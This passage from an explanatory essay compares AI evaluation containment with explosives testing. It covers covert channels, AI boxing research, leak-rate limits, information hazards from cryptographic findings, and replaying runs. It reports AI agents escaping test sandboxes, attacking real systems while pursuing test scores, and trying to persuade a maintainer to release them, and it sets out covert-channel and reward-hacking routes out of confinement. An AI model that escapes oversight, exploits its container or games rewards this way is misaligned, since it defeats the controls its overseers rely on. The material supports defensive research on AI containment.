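- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. The program could alternate between heavy and light work while its owner, using the same computer, watched how much everything else slowed down.

The last method is slow and error-prone, but the program can use an error-correcting code to get the message through reliably.

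A customer could prevent all of this by forbidding the program to call any other program. Lampson considered that impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A more workable rule lets a confined program call another only if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. Access to OpenAI's package service broke this rule, because the service was neither confined nor trustworthy.

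For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into them. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so the program could not influence the amount. The operating system could disguise the program's workload by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Such measures can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry information.

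### Programs that look for a way out

Hot gas escapes through the weakest seal. It will do so again under the same conditions, so engineers can find the seal and replace it. Lampson's dishonest program is also fairly predictable, because it can use only the tricks its author gave it. An AI agent can work out a new trick during the run. After OpenAI made repairs in July, its agents soon got out again.

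Researchers foresaw part of this problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined an AI version of the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. *Thinking inside the box* considered an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and found that even this would be difficult to control.

One strict proposal would let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so the AI would need at least 128 answers to pass on a 256-bit encryption key. Babcock and colleagues accepted that this restriction would work, but objected that it would make the AI much less useful and much harder to study.

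They also explained why a system with a harmless goal might try to get out. In their example, a developer trains an AI to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number its memory can hold. If the test software stores scores in a larger format, an even higher score may be possible, so the AI has a reason to look for bugs in that software too. Those bugs could give it control of the computer running the test.

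The example was speculative in 2016, but it resembles what happened in ExploitGym, where OpenAI's agents attacked real systems while trying to solve test problems. The example also suggests that a developer should pay attention to what the test rewards, since an AI can attack its container without wanting to be free.

Blocking connections is only part of what Babcock and colleagues wanted from a container. It should also:

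- protect the test's records from the AI
- contain alarms that the AI can neither inspect nor remove
- prevent experiments running at the same time from communicating
- allow the team to restore the hardware completely afterward

An air gap does little for any of these.

In a later paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software flaws for entries on common sandboxing products. Every major product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They recommended combining several different barriers so that one flaw would not defeat them all.

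These early papers also warned that an AI could persuade people to release it. Their evidence was a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its guards to let it out, although they had money at stake. The experiment showed only what one person could do to another in a game. In the AISI tests, an agent tried to persuade the software maintainer, who refused. So far, the warnings about software flaws have held up better than those about persuasion, but one refusal is little reassurance about stronger models.

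In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) combined known ideas into one multilayered design, borrowing from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. Turchin regarded confinement as an addition to other measures. Babcock and colleagues likewise saw a container as a place to develop and test safer systems, since they did not expect it to hold a superior intelligence forever.

### How slow a leak has to be

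In 1985, the US Department of Defense made Lampson's less demanding option, a limit on the leak rate, official guidance in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes more than 100 bits a second as a high rate, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It lists less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that a system be able to record the use of any channel that could carry more than 1 bit every ten seconds.

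These figures are an attempt at something like a safe distance for information. To see how much protection they give, divide the size of the secret by the rate of the leak:

T = S / R

T is the time in seconds, S the size in bits and R the rate in bits per second. A byte is 8 bits, so a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. The table assumes a steady leak with no errors.

| What leaks | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 bits a second | At 1 bit a second |
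|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1 terabyte) | 93 days | About 2,500 years | About 250,000 years |
| Short secret (1 kilobyte) | 8 milliseconds | 80 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 0.26 milliseconds | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

A rate limit on outgoing data protects model weights well because the weights are very large and a model's text answers are small. Rinberg and colleagues, who studied such limits, give this reason. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025, and its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how they use the size of the weights as a security advantage.

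The protection depends on how low the developer can set the limit on outgoing data. If its customers need a terabyte of text a day, the limit must allow that much, and a thief who could use the whole connection could take a terabyte of weights in a day. Compressing the weights would shorten the theft. A research site that sends out only occasional reports can have a much lower limit.

Somebody also has to notice the leak before it finishes. A 93-day delay would have given OpenAI enough time to notice in the Hugging Face case, but it would not have been long enough for Anthropic in the earliest of its incidents.

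No practical limit on connection speed is low enough to protect a short secret. A kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, which may be enough to explain the central idea of an attack. To make a kilobyte take 93 days to send, the developer would have to restrict the connection to 1 bit every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which would be too slow for the test's own results.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that even a channel with an average capacity of zero can leak a short message. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 units, so the average rate is:

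n / (2^n − 1)

The average falls toward zero as the message gets longer, but the first four bits get through without error in only 15 units. Capacity describes the long run, so a short secret may leak well before the average gets close to zero.

They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer specifies how long a message matters, how quickly it would have to leak, and how accurate it would have to be to do harm. For an AI site, this means setting separate limits for weights and for dangerous text. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, a study of covert channels, similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise.

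Moskowitz and Kang doubted that designers could eliminate covert channels from practical secure systems, partly because the remedies make the systems worse. In one of their examples, a database makes an update only if every user's copy accepts it, so a dishonest user can send a signal by refusing. Random refusals would disguise the signal but would also block honest updates. If each of 15 users refused 10% of the time, an honest update would need about five attempts on average, and if each refused 35% of the time, it would need about 640.

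When a link carries data into a secure system, the sender may want confirmation that each message has arrived, but a program on the secure side could leak information by varying how quickly it responds. A device called a "pump" reduces this risk. It stores each message, confirms receipt itself, and passes the message on, adding random delays to the confirmations so that the program can't easily use their timing to signal. For an isolated AI site, a pump would be more convenient than a strictly one-way link, which sends no confirmation, but slightly less secure, because the delays still depend partly on how fast the secure side responds.

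### When the test result is the hazard

The pressure trace from an explosion, a graph of pressure over time, can help an engineer design a wall but is of little use to someone who steals it. The record of an AI evaluation, however, may contain a working attack. The method is then available to everyone who reads the record to score it, audit it or check it for misconduct, and to anyone who breaks into a system that stores a copy.

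The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard account of this kind of risk, limits the term to harm from true information and distinguishes several ways of passing it on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard needs only a general idea, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others do it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even one already public.

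In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself and existed long before anyone ran the tests, which created only the knowledge of them.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

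The companies dealt with the data hazard by withholding the methods. They could not avoid the other two hazards while also warning the public, because attackers learn from any announcement that there is something to find. Bostrom notes that secrecy can attract attention too. *Spycatcher*, which he describes as rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, people online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A separate Anthropic paper about possible weaknesses in two post-quantum methods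 added to the confusion.

The companies' choice was still reasonable, because defenders can act on the warning without knowing the method. An organization that replaces all its older public-key cryptography doesn't need to know which part is weak, although knowing would help it decide what to replace first. For many other dangerous findings, the warning alone would be less useful. The owner of a faulty program, for example, usually needs to know where the fault is to repair it.

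Anthropic had taken a different approach in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that a model helped researchers find. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. A developer can judge whether a result affects systems in use only after seeing it, so it must protect every result until someone has made that judgment.

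### Proving a discovery without giving it away

A secret method is also hard for outsiders to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because the discoverer can send others the code and let them see it recover keys. But sending the code also reveals the method. An attack that only saves some computing time is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still need to make sure it proves the right statement, and the proof may reveal how the attack works.

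The discoverer of a complete attack could demonstrate it while keeping the code secret. An outsider would create a new key, choose a message and ask the discoverer to forge a signature. A correct forgery would show that the attack works without revealing how. The outsider would still learn that such an attack is possible, so this reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard.

Securing the results is not enough, because anyone with the model might use it to repeat the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop such attacks. They can't control models elsewhere. If two companies made such discoveries separately within months, a third could too, and the statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones.

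Some people conclude that developers should not run such tests at all. Bostrom's warning that research intended for defense produces information an enemy may obtain supports them. For example, a country might be wise not to develop weapons that destroy electronics if it relies heavily on electronics itself, since its enemies would benefit more from the knowledge. The companies reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

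The companies have the better argument for cryptography, where a replacement already exists and defenders can use the time to switch to it. Their argument would be weaker for a test that asked a model for a new biological weapon with no known treatment. The developer would be creating dangerous information years before anyone could use it for protection, and might learn enough from a test that stopped before the model produced the full method.

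### Physical hazards that last

Some of these differences are smaller for other physical hazards. The plutonium dust that the gravel roofs at Pantex are meant to trap would remain long after an explosion. At Livermore, beryllium from past shots caused no visible harm, and staff could measure it only by taking samples. Some rocket propellants are dangerous even if they never explode. Vapor from a spill of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, can drift well beyond the test stand.

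People who handle these materials deal with hazards that are invisible and remain after the test. They control who enters, take samples before letting people back in, and keep contaminated equipment separate. An AI developer could similarly keep the records of a dangerous evaluation on the isolated machines until someone has examined them.

But these substances don't multiply. A gram of plutonium that escapes is still a gram after it spreads across a field, only more dilute, and workers may be able to collect some of it. A file that escapes can be copied in full to a thousand places by the next day, and nobody can confirm that they have deleted every copy. Some information does become harmless much sooner than plutonium, however. The cryptographic weaknesses will matter far less once people have moved to the new standards, except for old encrypted messages that someone has saved.

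A pressure trace can also be harmful. Weapons laboratories classify much of the data from their hydrodynamic tests because it could help another country design a nuclear weapon. These laboratories already run tests that need both a strong chamber and strict control of the data, and some AI evaluations need the same combination.

### AI harms that need physical steps

Information leaked from an AI run is easy to copy, but some of it is hard to use for harm. Bostrom lists a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon as a data hazard, but somebody with the blueprint would still need nuclear material, specialized equipment and skilled people. A government can restrict access to these even after the blueprint has leaked. An attack on software needs little more than a computer, so there may be nothing left to stop it once the method is out. When deciding how strictly to isolate an evaluation, a developer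 should therefore consider how much more a person who obtained the result would have to do to cause harm.

When an AI model controls machinery, the danger is physical from the start. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes what changes when engineers move a robot's software from a simulation to real equipment. A delayed command that produces a wrong number in the simulation can move a powered arm on the real equipment. The test then needs a guarded area and an emergency stop that works independently of the model. The stop command gives no independent protection if it has to wait in the same blocked software queue as the robot's other commands.

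The explosives rules apply almost directly to tests in which a model controls a robot arm. The arm's reach and force are limited, so a person outside the fence is safe from it. But if the model also has an internet connection, the fence doesn't limit what it can do through that connection.

### Runs that can be paused and replayed

Unlike an explosives engineer, an AI developer can also halt a run partway through, save the state of the model and its test machines, and continue later or start again from the same point. Anthropic's researchers could restart their models from within an incident, whereas Livermore's investigators could not rerun the shot that leaked.

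Singh and colleagues note that analysts already use isolated test networks to replay break-ins under controlled conditions. The analysts can give the attacker the same access each time and compare how different defenses perform. An explosives team that wants to compare two walls has to build both and set off two charges, which may not behave identically.

Cheap repetition also makes rare behavior easier to find. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

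1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 300. No laboratory could afford 300 full-scale rocket explosions. However, these probabilities apply only to the conditions tested, so a model that behaves well in 300 runs without internet access may still behave badly with access.

It is hard to replay a test exactly. Babcock and colleagues wanted all the randomness in a test to come from a recorded starting number, so that a repeated run would give the same result. But large AI systems divide their calculations among many chips, and small differences in timing can change the outcome. A live website may also have changed since the first run. Isolation helps with this second problem, because a developer can save and restore everything inside a closed test environment but can't do the same with the internet.

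A replay can also recreate the hazard. If the original run produced a working attack, a successful replay will produce it again, along with another set of records to protect.
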